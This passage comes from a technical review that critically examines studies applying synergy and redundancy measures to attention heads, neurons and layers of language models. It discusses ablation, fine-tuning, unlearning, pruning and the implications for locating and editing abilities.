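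Suppose the two heads behave like the non-interacting units in the previous section, which each had a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value and together provided 2.4 bits.

| Term (now → next token) | Two independent heads | Two identical heads |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant → redundant | 0 | 1.2 |
| Redundant → synergistic, and the reverse | 1.2 each | 0 |
| Unique to a head → unique to the same head | 1.2 each | 0 |
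| Unique → synergistic, and the reverse (four terms) | −1.2 each | 0 |
| Synergistic → synergistic | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.2 |

(Values in bits under MMI. Terms not listed are zero.)

The persistent synergy is 2.4 bits, equal to the total, even though neither head helps predict the other. Four negative terms cancel the other positive terms. This is a stronger form of the two-bit copy fault, because the ordinary MMI decomposition attributes only half of such a total to synergy.

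A head therefore gets a high score if its output size changes smoothly from token to token and few other heads' output sizes change in the same way. Heads that cooperate may also score highly, but the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Under a redundancy rule that gives independent sources no redundancy, the independent pair would have no persistent synergy, so repeating the analysis with such a rule would show how much of the core remains.

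The same fault may explain a resemblance to the brain that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues emphasise. They treated the heads as a network, with the pairwise values as link strengths. The synergy network had high global efficiency, meaning that short paths connect most heads, and the redundancy network had high modularity, meaning that it falls into separate clusters. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the human brain. But if the heads fall into a few groups whose members rise and fall together, redundancy links heads within a group, which makes its network modular, and synergy links heads in different groups, which connects the whole network. Any system with such groups would show this contrast under this measure, which the brain study also used.

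### Checkpoints of Pythia-1B

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether training produces the core in Pythia-1B, an open model whose developers saved copies at many points during training. At the earliest checkpoints, the scores showed no pattern across the layers. The inverted U, with high scores in the middle layers, formed gradually and then remained. The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't produce it.

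These results cannot show whether synergy grew. With N heads, the synergy ranks and the redundancy ranks both run from 1 to N, so their average difference is zero at every checkpoint. If three heads have synergies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, and training reduces these to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits, the ranks stay the same even though synergy has fallen by 90%. The score can only show synergy shifting between heads relative to redundancy. The published curves are also rescaled to a common range, so they don't show how large the differences between layers are.

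Ranking also magnifies small differences. The heads in an untrained model may all have nearly the same synergy, but ranking still spreads them from first to last, so the disorder at the early checkpoints might be noise around a common value. If each checkpoint generated its own 100 tokens, the texts also differed, and barely trained models often produce repetitive text. Running every checkpoint on the same fixed text and publishing the average synergy and redundancy in bits would resolve both problems.

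Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite Tax and colleagues as earlier evidence that representations move from redundancy to synergy during training. In that study, however, unique information, not synergy, overtook redundancy. The Pythia result doesn't establish this shift either, since it doesn't include totals for redundancy or synergy.

### Removing heads and adding noise

The best support for the importance of high-scoring heads comes from experiments that interfere with them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues first switched heads off one after another, from the highest score down, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. If p is the intact model's probability distribution over the next token and q the damaged model's, the divergence over T tokens is

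D = (1/T) Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) log( pₜ(x) / qₜ(x) ),

where x runs over all possible tokens. Both models read the text that the intact model wrote, so an early mistake by the damaged model can't send it down a different path. Removing heads in order of their score changed the predictions more than removing them in random order, which the experiment repeated five times. This held for all four models tested, including DeepSeek V2 Lite with its experts.

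The divergence measures change but not harm, so a second test used MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues took the top 25 per cent of heads and added random noise to the weights that form each head's query (which determines the weights of its average) and write its output. In the mixture-of-experts model, they added noise to all the weights of the chosen experts. Accuracy fell much further than with noise in random heads, and it fell least with noise in the most redundant heads.

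This agrees with the lesion results of Proca and colleagues, and comparing with random heads is better than comparing the two ends of the ranking. But the random heads came from all layers, while most high-scoring heads lie in the middle, so the experiment can't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Heads at different depths have different functions. Noise in a middle layer also passes through many later layers that were not trained to deal with it, while noise in one of the last layers passes through few.

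Some evidence suggests that depth alone does not explain the damage. Several studies cited in the paper found that models can lose middle layers without much loss of performance, so depth alone should have made the damage smaller. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies tested tasks that need little integration. If they are right, middle layers could matter on MATH for reasons unrelated to the synergy score.

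A fairer control would choose as many random heads from each layer as that layer has in the top 25 per cent. An even better test would disturb the higher-scoring half of the heads in each layer and compare the result with disturbing the lower-scoring half. Both could use the scores the study already has. Even if the difference survived, it might show only that heads without a near-duplicate are hard to replace, which could also explain the lesion results in small networks.

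### Fine-tuning half of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether training the high-scoring heads improves a model more than training others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each condition five times independently.

One set of runs used reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems for 5,000 steps. The method, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem, here eight per step, and makes the better ones more likely. The other set used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, here from the OpenMathInstruct-2 collection. All models were then tested on the MATH benchmark.

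| Training method | Synergistic half against random half | Synergistic half against redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | better, g ≈ 1.4 | better, g ≈ 5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across runs, with a correction for small samples. It doesn't measure how many points of accuracy a model gained, because a small gain gives a large g when results vary little between runs.

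The advantage over random heads is uncertain. With five runs per condition, g = 1.4 corresponds to a t statistic of about 2.4 and a P value of about 0.04 in a standard two-sample test, and the 95 per cent interval for g runs from roughly 0 to 2.8. The advantage over redundant heads is far too large to be chance, so the evidence is stronger that training only the redundant half works badly. Depth could again be the reason, since that half lies mostly in the first and last layers. In that case, a random half would avoid the problem because it includes heads from the middle layers.

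Another reason for doubt is that, for each reinforcement-learning run, the study reports the best of six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000, chosen by accuracy on the same benchmark it reports. The highest of six independent measurements lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the true value. If accuracy fluctuated by 1 point between checkpoints in one condition and by 2 points in another, this selection alone would give the second an advantage of about 1.3 points. The real bias is probably smaller, because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems would remove it.

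The lack of a difference under supervised fine-tuning also has several possible causes. Five runs per condition would detect a true effect of 1.4 only about half the time, but would almost certainly detect one of 5.0, so something about the two settings did differ. That could be the learning method, the data or both. The reinforcement-learning runs trained only on the MATH training problems, while the supervised runs used OpenMathInstruct-2, which combines solutions to those problems with solutions to easier school problems and to new problems that a language model wrote.

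Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast by citing earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning favours memorising and reinforcement learning favours generalising. Riedl and Rosas go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is needed to unlock synergistic representations. Testing supervised training on solutions to the MATH problems alone, and reinforcement learning on the full mix in OpenMathInstruct-2, would show whether the contrast comes from the training method or the data.

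All of these experiments leave out most of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token's state at a time and hold a large share of the weights. Heads add their outputs to the state, so any more complex combination of two heads' outputs happens later, in an MLP or another head. Scores for pairs of heads can't show where that happens. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite are themselves MLPs, and their scores followed the same pattern across layers, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to attention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list the MLPs as future work.

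### A second study, with easier and harder questions

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*. They applied the same measure to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with output lengths as the series and the same two persistent terms, but used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the text. They subtracted each head's redundancy from its synergy in bits before ranking the heads.

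The same layer pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, where synergy dominated in layers 11 to 23 and redundancy in the layers before and after. Zhang and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, either from the most synergistic to the most redundant, in the reverse order, or at random. Removing the most synergistic heads first did by far the most damage, reducing performance by "up to 400 percent". The paper doesn't define this figure, which may be a rise in the model's error, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 per cent. The random heads were again not matched for depth. The study also uses the same measure, which can't tell cooperating heads from independent ones.

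Zhang and colleagues add a comparison of task difficulty, which bears on whether harder tasks raise synergy. They used ARC, a collection of multiple-choice school science questions divided into an Easy set and a Challenge set. They plotted the heads as points on a plane, with strongly linked heads close together. Synergistic and redundant heads were mixed on the Easy set but formed two clearly separated groups on the Challenge set. Zhang and colleagues call this a physical phase transition, and argue that the model saves energy by not specialising when a task is simple.

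The evidence is weaker than these terms suggest. The comparison rests on two pictures, with no measure of how far the groups separate and no test of whether another sample of questions would give the same picture. Showing a sudden transition would require a series of difficulty levels with an abrupt change between two of them, and the comparison has only two levels. The "energy" measures how much a layer changes the size and direction of the model's state, not how much computation the model does. A standard model performs the same operations for each token whether the question is easy or hard.

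The pictures also show how the heads are arranged, not how much synergy they have. Proca and colleagues found a higher synergy share on 3-bit than on 2-bit XOR. A comparable measurement here would be the average synergy and redundancy in bits for each set of questions, with answers of equal length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues could make a similar comparison with their existing data. They order their six prompt categories by increasing cognitive complexity, but average the results over all of them.

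### Decompositions with other sources and targets

Other work from 2026 decomposes information in language models using sources other than the models' components. Its values can't be compared with those for attention heads, but they show what else the method can reveal.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examine unlearning, an attempt to make a trained model forget certain data. The two sources are the model's final hidden states for a text before and after unlearning, and the target is whether that text belonged to the data to be forgotten. Information unique to the original model counts as removed, and redundant information counts as remaining. They estimate the redundant part by training two simple classifiers, one on each state, and requiring their predictions to agree.

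On a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles, the algorithms gradient ascent and RMU left 0.41 and 0.08 bits of residual information in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bits. Models with more residual information were easier to attack, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. This supports using redundancy as a warning sign, but the exact values are doubtful. The removed and remaining information should add up to what the original model carried, so the total should be the same for both algorithms. For the Llama model, the total is 0.63 bits with gradient ascent and 0.89 with RMU, so part of the difference between the algorithms must come from estimation. Goel and colleagues don't report synergy.

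Halder and colleagues decompose a model's written reasoning. One source is the current step, the other is all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. The method converts each to a numerical embedding and sorts the embeddings into discrete groups. A step counts as repetitive if

Red − η · max{ Uni, Syn } > 0,

where Red is the redundant information, Uni is what only the current step provides, Syn is the synergy and η is a constant of at least 1. On steps that people had labelled as redundant or not, this rule was over 10 points more accurate than methods based on similarity or on total information gained.

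Halder and colleagues' index for a whole chain of reasoning counts its repetitive steps. On GSM8K, the index's rank correlation with chain length was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Some of this correlation is built in, because a longer chain has more steps that can count as repetitive. To avoid that problem, a second test fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains with different average values of the index. The models trained on less repetitive chains reasoned more efficiently, as judged by another language model, and mostly kept their accuracy.

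*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses two passages of text as sources and a later passage as the target. It measures how much the model's probability for the target rises when the model can use one source, the other or both, compared with neither. Suppose each source alone doubles the probability, a gain of 1 bit, and both together multiply it by 16, a gain of 4 bits. Synergy then exceeds redundancy by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 bits. The method also blocks attention between the two sources. Otherwise the model's representation of the second source could already contain information from the first, and information that depends on both would appear to come from one.

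Synergy can also be measured between whole models. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten agents try to reach a hidden total. Each agent proposes a number, and the only feedback is "too high" or "too low". The sources are two agents' current guesses, and the target is their next guesses. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group succeeded, but their interaction did (P = 0.014), and groups did better only when they had both. The redundancy reflects the agents' shared goal, and the synergy reflects their different roles.

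## What the results imply about where abilities are stored

Proca and colleagues describe two ways a network could hold two tasks. It can give each task its own group of units, or it can use the same units for both and tell the tasks apart by how the units behave together. Separate groups rely on unique and redundant information, and shared units on synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe synergistic representations as strictly de-localised. They expect modular interpretability, which explains a network one part at a time, to fail on them, and they expect more capable systems to move from redundancy towards synergy when resources are limited. Together, these claims suggest an argument about large models:

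1. Skills that combine several inputs rest on synergistic codes.
2. A synergistic code belongs to no single unit.
3. More capable models rely on such codes more.
4. The abilities of large models are therefore spread over combinations of units, and they are hard to find, remove or foresee by studying units singly.

The experiments on small networks only partly support the claim about skills. A task can require synergy between its inputs even when every unit in the last layer carries the finished answer, and in the image classifiers of Ehrlich and colleagues, information moved into single units during training. The claim about more capable models has even less support, because none of the studies on language models compares the number of bits of synergy between units in weaker and stronger models. Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would still depend on how much information synergistic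 codes can hold and how hard they are to read.

### How much a group of units can hold

One reason to expect capable models to use synergy is its large capacity. Proca and colleagues write that synergy relies on combinations of neurons, so its capacity grows exponentially with the size of the system. Riedl and Rosas make a similar argument from the number of synergistic terms in the decomposition, which grows even faster. However, having more possible combinations does not necessarily mean that a network holds more synergistic information.

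Three binary units a, b and c have seven parities: a, b, c, a⊕b, a⊕c, b⊕c and a⊕b⊕c, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The first three determine the other four, so only three of the seven are independent, and together they amount to 3 bits. In general, n binary units have 2ⁿ − 1 parities, but no code can store more than n bits in them, because they have 2ⁿ possible patterns and a variable with 2ⁿ values has an entropy of at most n bits.

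Riedl and Rosas cite Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, for the claim about capacity, but the calculation there shows linear growth. Rosas and colleagues define synergy as the most information one can reveal about a group without revealing anything about any single member. For n fair coins, one can reveal whether each coin matches the next, which gives n − 1 bits. This leaves two possible patterns, one being the other with every coin flipped, so each coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. No scheme can reveal more, because it may not reveal anything about any one coin, and once that coin is known, at most n − 1 bits remain to be learned.

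| Binary units | Bits held by copies of one unit | Bits held as separate facts | Most bits held in combinations alone | Parities of two or more units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Synergistic storage therefore has far more capacity than redundant storage, but slightly less than storing facts separately. Units with more than two levels raise all these limits in proportion, but the growth is still not exponential.

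Rosas and colleagues also prove that, as a group grows, combinations of its members can carry almost all of its information even if no subgroup up to some fixed size reveals anything. A large network could therefore store information that can't be read from single units, pairs or groups of ten, with little loss of capacity. It would not gain capacity by doing so.

The number of questions that can be answered from a group of units does grow exponentially with the group's size. Ten binary units can identify any one of 1,024 items, and later layers can compute any of the 1,013 parities of two or more units. This may be what Proca and colleagues have in mind when they connect synergy with flexibility. But the later layers need weights to compute each answer, and the ten units can support all these answers even when each unit stores a separate fact.

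### Synergistic but easy to read

Suppose f and g are independent fair bits, and one unit carries the sum f + g while another carries g. A sum of 0 means that f is 0 and a sum of 2 means that f is 1, but a sum of 1, which occurs half the time, leaves f undecided. The first unit therefore provides half a bit about f. The second unit provides nothing about f on its own, but the two together determine it. MMI gives no redundancy and half a bit of synergy, as does every rule that keeps the parts non-negative.

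This code is easy to read, because subtracting one unit from the other gives f. The amount of synergy does not indicate how hard a code is to read. If g can take any value from 0 to 9 with equal probability, the sum alone provides only 0.1 bits of information about f and synergy rises to 0.9 bits, but the same subtraction still works.

| What the two units carry | Synergy about f (bits) | Best accuracy for f from a weighted sum and a threshold |
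|---|---|---|
| f and g | 0 | 100% |
| f + g and g, with g from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| f + g and g, with g from 0 to 9 | 0.9 | 100% |
| f XOR g and g | 1 | 75% |

A weighted sum can read every code except XOR. The two middle codes are what interpretability researchers call linear features. The activations of a layer can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A linear feature is a direction in that space, and a weighted sum of the activations reads it. The feature has a definite location even though no single unit contains it, and a researcher with labelled examples can find it by fitting a linear classifier. If the axes are changed so that one of them is the difference between the two units, f lies on that axis and the synergy disappears, although the network's computation is the same.

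Synergistic information is therefore not necessarily hard to locate. Synergy between units shows that a code does not line up with the units, but the code may still have a simple location. This distinction is especially important in language models, because their attention heads add their outputs into a shared state, and later layers read weighted sums of that state's components.

Riedl and Rosas list superposition among the things that researchers call synergy. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which works if few features are active at once. For example, two units can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Telling the features apart requires both units, so a measure of synergy between units may well be positive, but each feature is still one direction. Deleting one direction shortens the other two by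 about 13 per cent and leaves them pointing opposite ways, so they can still be separated. Superposition makes an edit less clean without making the feature impossible to find.

A direct test would compare the information a pair of units carries about a target with the amount the best linear classifier can recover from them. If the classifier recovers nearly all of it, the synergy reflects the choice of axes. If it fails, as with XOR, the result gives some support to the argument for distributed storage. Proca and colleagues could run this test on the activations they recorded, using each input bit and the correct answer as targets.

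Riedl and Rosas also cite work on how language models track the beliefs of characters in a story. By their account, models represent each character separately and use dedicated heads to integrate these representations when one character's beliefs depend on another's. If so, the integration happens in a small set of heads that an experimenter can switch off.

### Removing parts of large models

If the networks of Proca and colleagues became more synergistic because they had too little room, a wide network could instead store facts separately or keep extra copies of them. Riedl and Rosas list width as a factor that lowers synergy and depth as one that raises it. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper.

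Recent work on pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to reduce the computation it needs, finds that some layers matter more than others. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments that removed the layers of language models one at a time. Removing some early layers in Qwen and some deeper layers in Llama had minimal effect. Removing certain other layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, while summarisation scores stayed largely stable. The layers whose removal did the most damage differed between model families and between tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also reports that a layer's importance depends strongly on the task, with shallow layers mattering most for retrieval and middle-to-deep layers for reasoning and generation.

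The dependence on the task supports the view of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that middle layers appear redundant because the tests are too easy. The differences between Qwen, Mistral and Llama are harder to reconcile with the idea that every model has one synergistic core in its middle. Because a layer contains many units, removing it shows that something in it mattered, but not whether the units held that information jointly, separately or in copies.

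Some models fail after much smaller losses. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports the smallest number of neurons whose removal caused a catastrophic loss of performance in each of 21 language models. In a model with 72 billion parameters and over 1.1 billion neurons, removing three was enough. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The critical neurons were mostly in the outer layers, and performance collapsed suddenly as they were disrupted.

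*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found the same kind of weakness in models that process both images and text. Removing five neurons from LLaVA-1.5-7B, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of its 32 layers, left it producing only the token that ends a text. The same five neurons were critical for all ten categories of object tested. InstructBLIP, whose language model also has 7 billion parameters, did not collapse until at least 1,200 neurons were removed.

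These collapses affect everything the model does, so the removed neurons are not where a particular ability is stored. They may keep activations in the range that later layers expect. The collapses also don't prove that large models depend on fragile joint codes. If three neurons carried a code like XOR, removing the first would already destroy it. A sudden collapse only after the third is removed would better fit neurons that back one another up, though removing the weakest of the three first might also do little damage. Removing each neuron alone, each pair and then all three would distinguish these cases.

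The location of the critical neurons also complicates a simple picture of storage, because they are in the early and late layers, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call a "redundant periphery". Both findings can hold, since a layer can be redundant on average and still contain a few critical units, and the redundancy scores came from attention heads while the critical neurons are in the MLPs. But pruning the outer layers because they are redundant on average would risk removing those neurons.

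### Copies in wide layers

Studies of image classifiers provide evidence that width produces copies. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of several convolutional networks. Above a critical width, the neurons split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. The number of groups grew in proportion to the width. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a test of the same mechanism, in which a random subset of neurons from a wide final layer performed about as well as a complete network with the same width as the subset. This is expected if the layer contains many independent estimates of the same features.

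In such a layer, a researcher could recover the features from almost any large enough sample of neurons, and removing a few at random would have little effect. But Doimo and colleagues found this redundancy only when training used regularisation and drove the training error to zero. Language models do not usually fit their pretraining text perfectly, so their layers may not become redundant in this way. They also have far more to store than a classifier with ten or a hundred categories, so even a model with thousands of units per layer could be short of room.

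Gutknecht and colleagues provide evidence that very small layers can have spare capacity. Their digit classifiers had layers of five neurons with eight activation levels each, enough for 15 bits, while the digit's label takes only 3.3 bits. When they trained further networks with one randomly chosen neuron of a layer switched off on each pass, the layer's vulnerability fell about a hundredfold, with almost no change in accuracy. Removing one neuron from these layers after training reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in the standard networks.

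The degree of redundancy rose only moderately, and in only one layer. The information had become much more robust without becoming available from many more single neurons. Error-correcting codes work similarly. The Hamming (7,4) code, which Gutknecht and colleagues analyse, sends four message bits with three parity bits, so a receiver can repair any one flipped bit. Protecting four bits by majority vote among copies would require sending twelve bits instead of seven. Like the XOR code with copied halves, the Hamming code makes information held in combinations robust.

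Gutknecht and colleagues also removed single neurons from the standard networks. The information lost by removing a neuron while keeping all the others predicted the resulting fall in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over the three layers. Common measures of importance, such as the size of a neuron's weights, mostly did not predict it. The lesion experiments on logic gates lacked this conditional measure. However, it counts unique as well as synergistic information, so it identifies neurons that the others cannot replace, which are not necessarily neurons that cooperate.

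Autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, were more redundant and less vulnerable when their narrowest layer was wider, over a range of 12 to 20 neurons. Layers with up to 2,048 activations had almost no vulnerability, but this result is less informative because the target was the image itself. With over a thousand other activations, an observer can nearly always tell which image from a finite set is present, so a single activation can add almost nothing, whatever the network does. Measuring information about a simpler target, such as a property of the face in the image, would avoid this problem.

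### When a behaviour counts as emergent

Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Researchers more often use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, though the suddenness can be an artefact of the scoring method. Riedl and Rosas's criterion doesn't depend on how performance is scored, and it applies to groups of agents and to people working with AI as well as to the inside of a model.

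The "only if" in the criterion makes synergy necessary for emergence, but Riedl and Rosas treat positive synergy as sufficient in their analysis of human–AI teams. That condition is too easy to meet. Two noisy sensors meet it when a network simply adds their readings. The units that carry f + g and g also meet it, yet the same information no longer counts as emergent when f and g are on separate units. The criterion works better for ruling emergence out.

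Riedl and Rosas recognise part of this problem. They write that theory does not settle which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use. They recommend reporting results for an alternative choice of parts and a second redundancy measure, and checking the method on gates with known answers. They also warn that joint behaviour alone does not demonstrate a joint mechanism, and ask for ablations or comparisons of fitted models as evidence of one. A linear readout would be a useful addition to these checks.

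They answer four objections. They argue that simpler measures such as mutual information are not enough because these mix up synergy with redundancy, and that the decomposition explains what the simpler measures capture without having to replace them. They consider the O-information a useful summary, but say that claims of emergence still need the distinction between synergy and redundancy. They say that other frameworks, such as networks with links among more than two nodes, describe interactions without classifying the information they carry. They grant that language models, groups of agents and human–AI teams work by different mechanisms, and leave it to experiments to show whether one framework fits all three. None of these replies addresses whether a synergistic ability is hard to locate.

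Besides their prediction about grokking, they make four conjectures about what models can do. Three of them use "synergistic depth", which is how much a correct answer depends on considering several informative factors together.

| Subject | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven abilities | Accuracy falls with synergistic depth, after allowing for how hard people find the task | Accuracy is unrelated to depth, or human difficulty explains the pattern |
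| Reasoning in steps | Reasoning models have less synergy per pass than base models, and extra computation helps less on deeper tasks | Reasoning models have equal or more synergy per pass |
| Instructions split over several turns | The loss of accuracy grows with depth and is zero for redundant tasks | The loss is unrelated to depth |
| Theory of mind (reasoning about others' beliefs) | Inputs about beliefs raise synergy in the middle layers but not elsewhere | Synergy in the middle layers does not change |

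The conjecture about uneven abilities is meant to explain why a model can pass a bar examination but fail a simple puzzle. Riedl and Rosas give the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, which many models got wrong. The distance suggests walking, but they argue that a model has to combine it with the purpose of the trip to see that the car is needed.

A single question with a fixed answer has no mutual information to decompose, so measuring its depth requires a family of questions. Suppose the errand either requires the car or does not, the distance is short or long, and all four cases are equally likely. The correct answer is to drive if the errand requires the car or the distance is long. This is an OR gate, which is an AND gate with 0 and 1 exchanged, so the two have the same synergy. That synergy is 0.5 bits under MMI but 0.311 bits under the method of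 Rosas and colleagues, so a task's depth depends on the measure. In the question that models failed, the errand alone determines the answer and the distance is irrelevant. The models may therefore have failed to ignore an irrelevant cue, rather than failed to combine two relevant ones.

The conjecture about reasoning in steps implies that reasoning models would be more capable while carrying less synergy inside, which conflicts with the claim that more capable models rely more on synergy. A model that writes out its reasoning can split a joint calculation into smaller ones. For example, it can find the parity of ten bits by updating a running parity one bit at a time, instead of combining all ten in one pass. Part of the ability then lies in the written text, where anyone can inspect it.

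The proposed test of this uses the rank scores of attention heads. These scores average zero in every model, so they cannot show that one model has less synergy than another. The test for theory of mind has a similar flaw, because a higher average score in the middle layers forces a lower average in the other layers. For both tests, synergy would have to be measured in bits.

### Editing, pruning and forecasting

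A model could store an ability in three ways, each with different consequences for changing the model or predicting what it will do.

| | Joint codes like XOR | Directions across units | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Damaging any one unit destroys the ability, along with anything else that uses the unit | Changing one direction is enough, with some effect on features that overlap it | The ability survives unless the edit reaches every copy |
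| Pruning | Small cuts can be costly, and units look useless when read singly | Cutting unneeded directions is safer than cutting whole units | Large cuts are safe until the last copies go |
| Forecasting | Units show nothing singly, so one must test combinations | A linear classifier can detect the information before the model uses it | Single units reveal the information |

The original argument is that distributed abilities are both hard to find and hard to remove. A code like XOR is hard to find but easy to destroy, because losing any one unit breaks it, while copies are easy to find and hard to remove. To be hard to do both to, a code would have to be joint and protected against the loss of units, like the XOR with copied halves or a code with parity checks. Such codes are possible, but the experiments on synergy have not tested for them in large models.

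The closest evidence on editing suggests that models hold copies of the same information. Goel and colleagues found that information about supposedly forgotten data was still readable after unlearning, and Liu and colleagues found that one of two editing methods worked better on models pretrained without dropout. In both cases the difficulty would come from information that remains elsewhere in the model rather than information that exists only in combinations of its parts. Anyone editing a fact should therefore test whether other parts of the model can still supply it.

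Scoring parts one at a time for pruning fails both when parts are copies and when they encode information jointly. If two layers are copies, removing either does no harm, so both look dispensable, but removing both does severe damage. If two layers work only together, neither looks useful alone. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates each layer's contribution in a way that accounts for its dependence on other layers. On LLaMA-2-7B, the method kept more accuracy than other pruning methods on ANLI, a reasoning test in three rounds of increasing difficulty. This result shows that layers depend on one another, but either copying or joint coding could explain it.

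The joint reading is the most worrying one for forecasting. If an ability consisted of codes like XOR, a developer could monitor every unit separately and see nothing before the ability appeared. Even the late jump in accuracy on parity tasks was foreseeable, however, because Barak and colleagues could follow the hidden progress in the weights. If abilities are directions, a developer can train linear classifiers on successive checkpoints and track how well they recover the relevant information. That would show whether a model has the information an ability needs, but not whether it will combine it, so developers would still have to test the model on tasks that need the combination.
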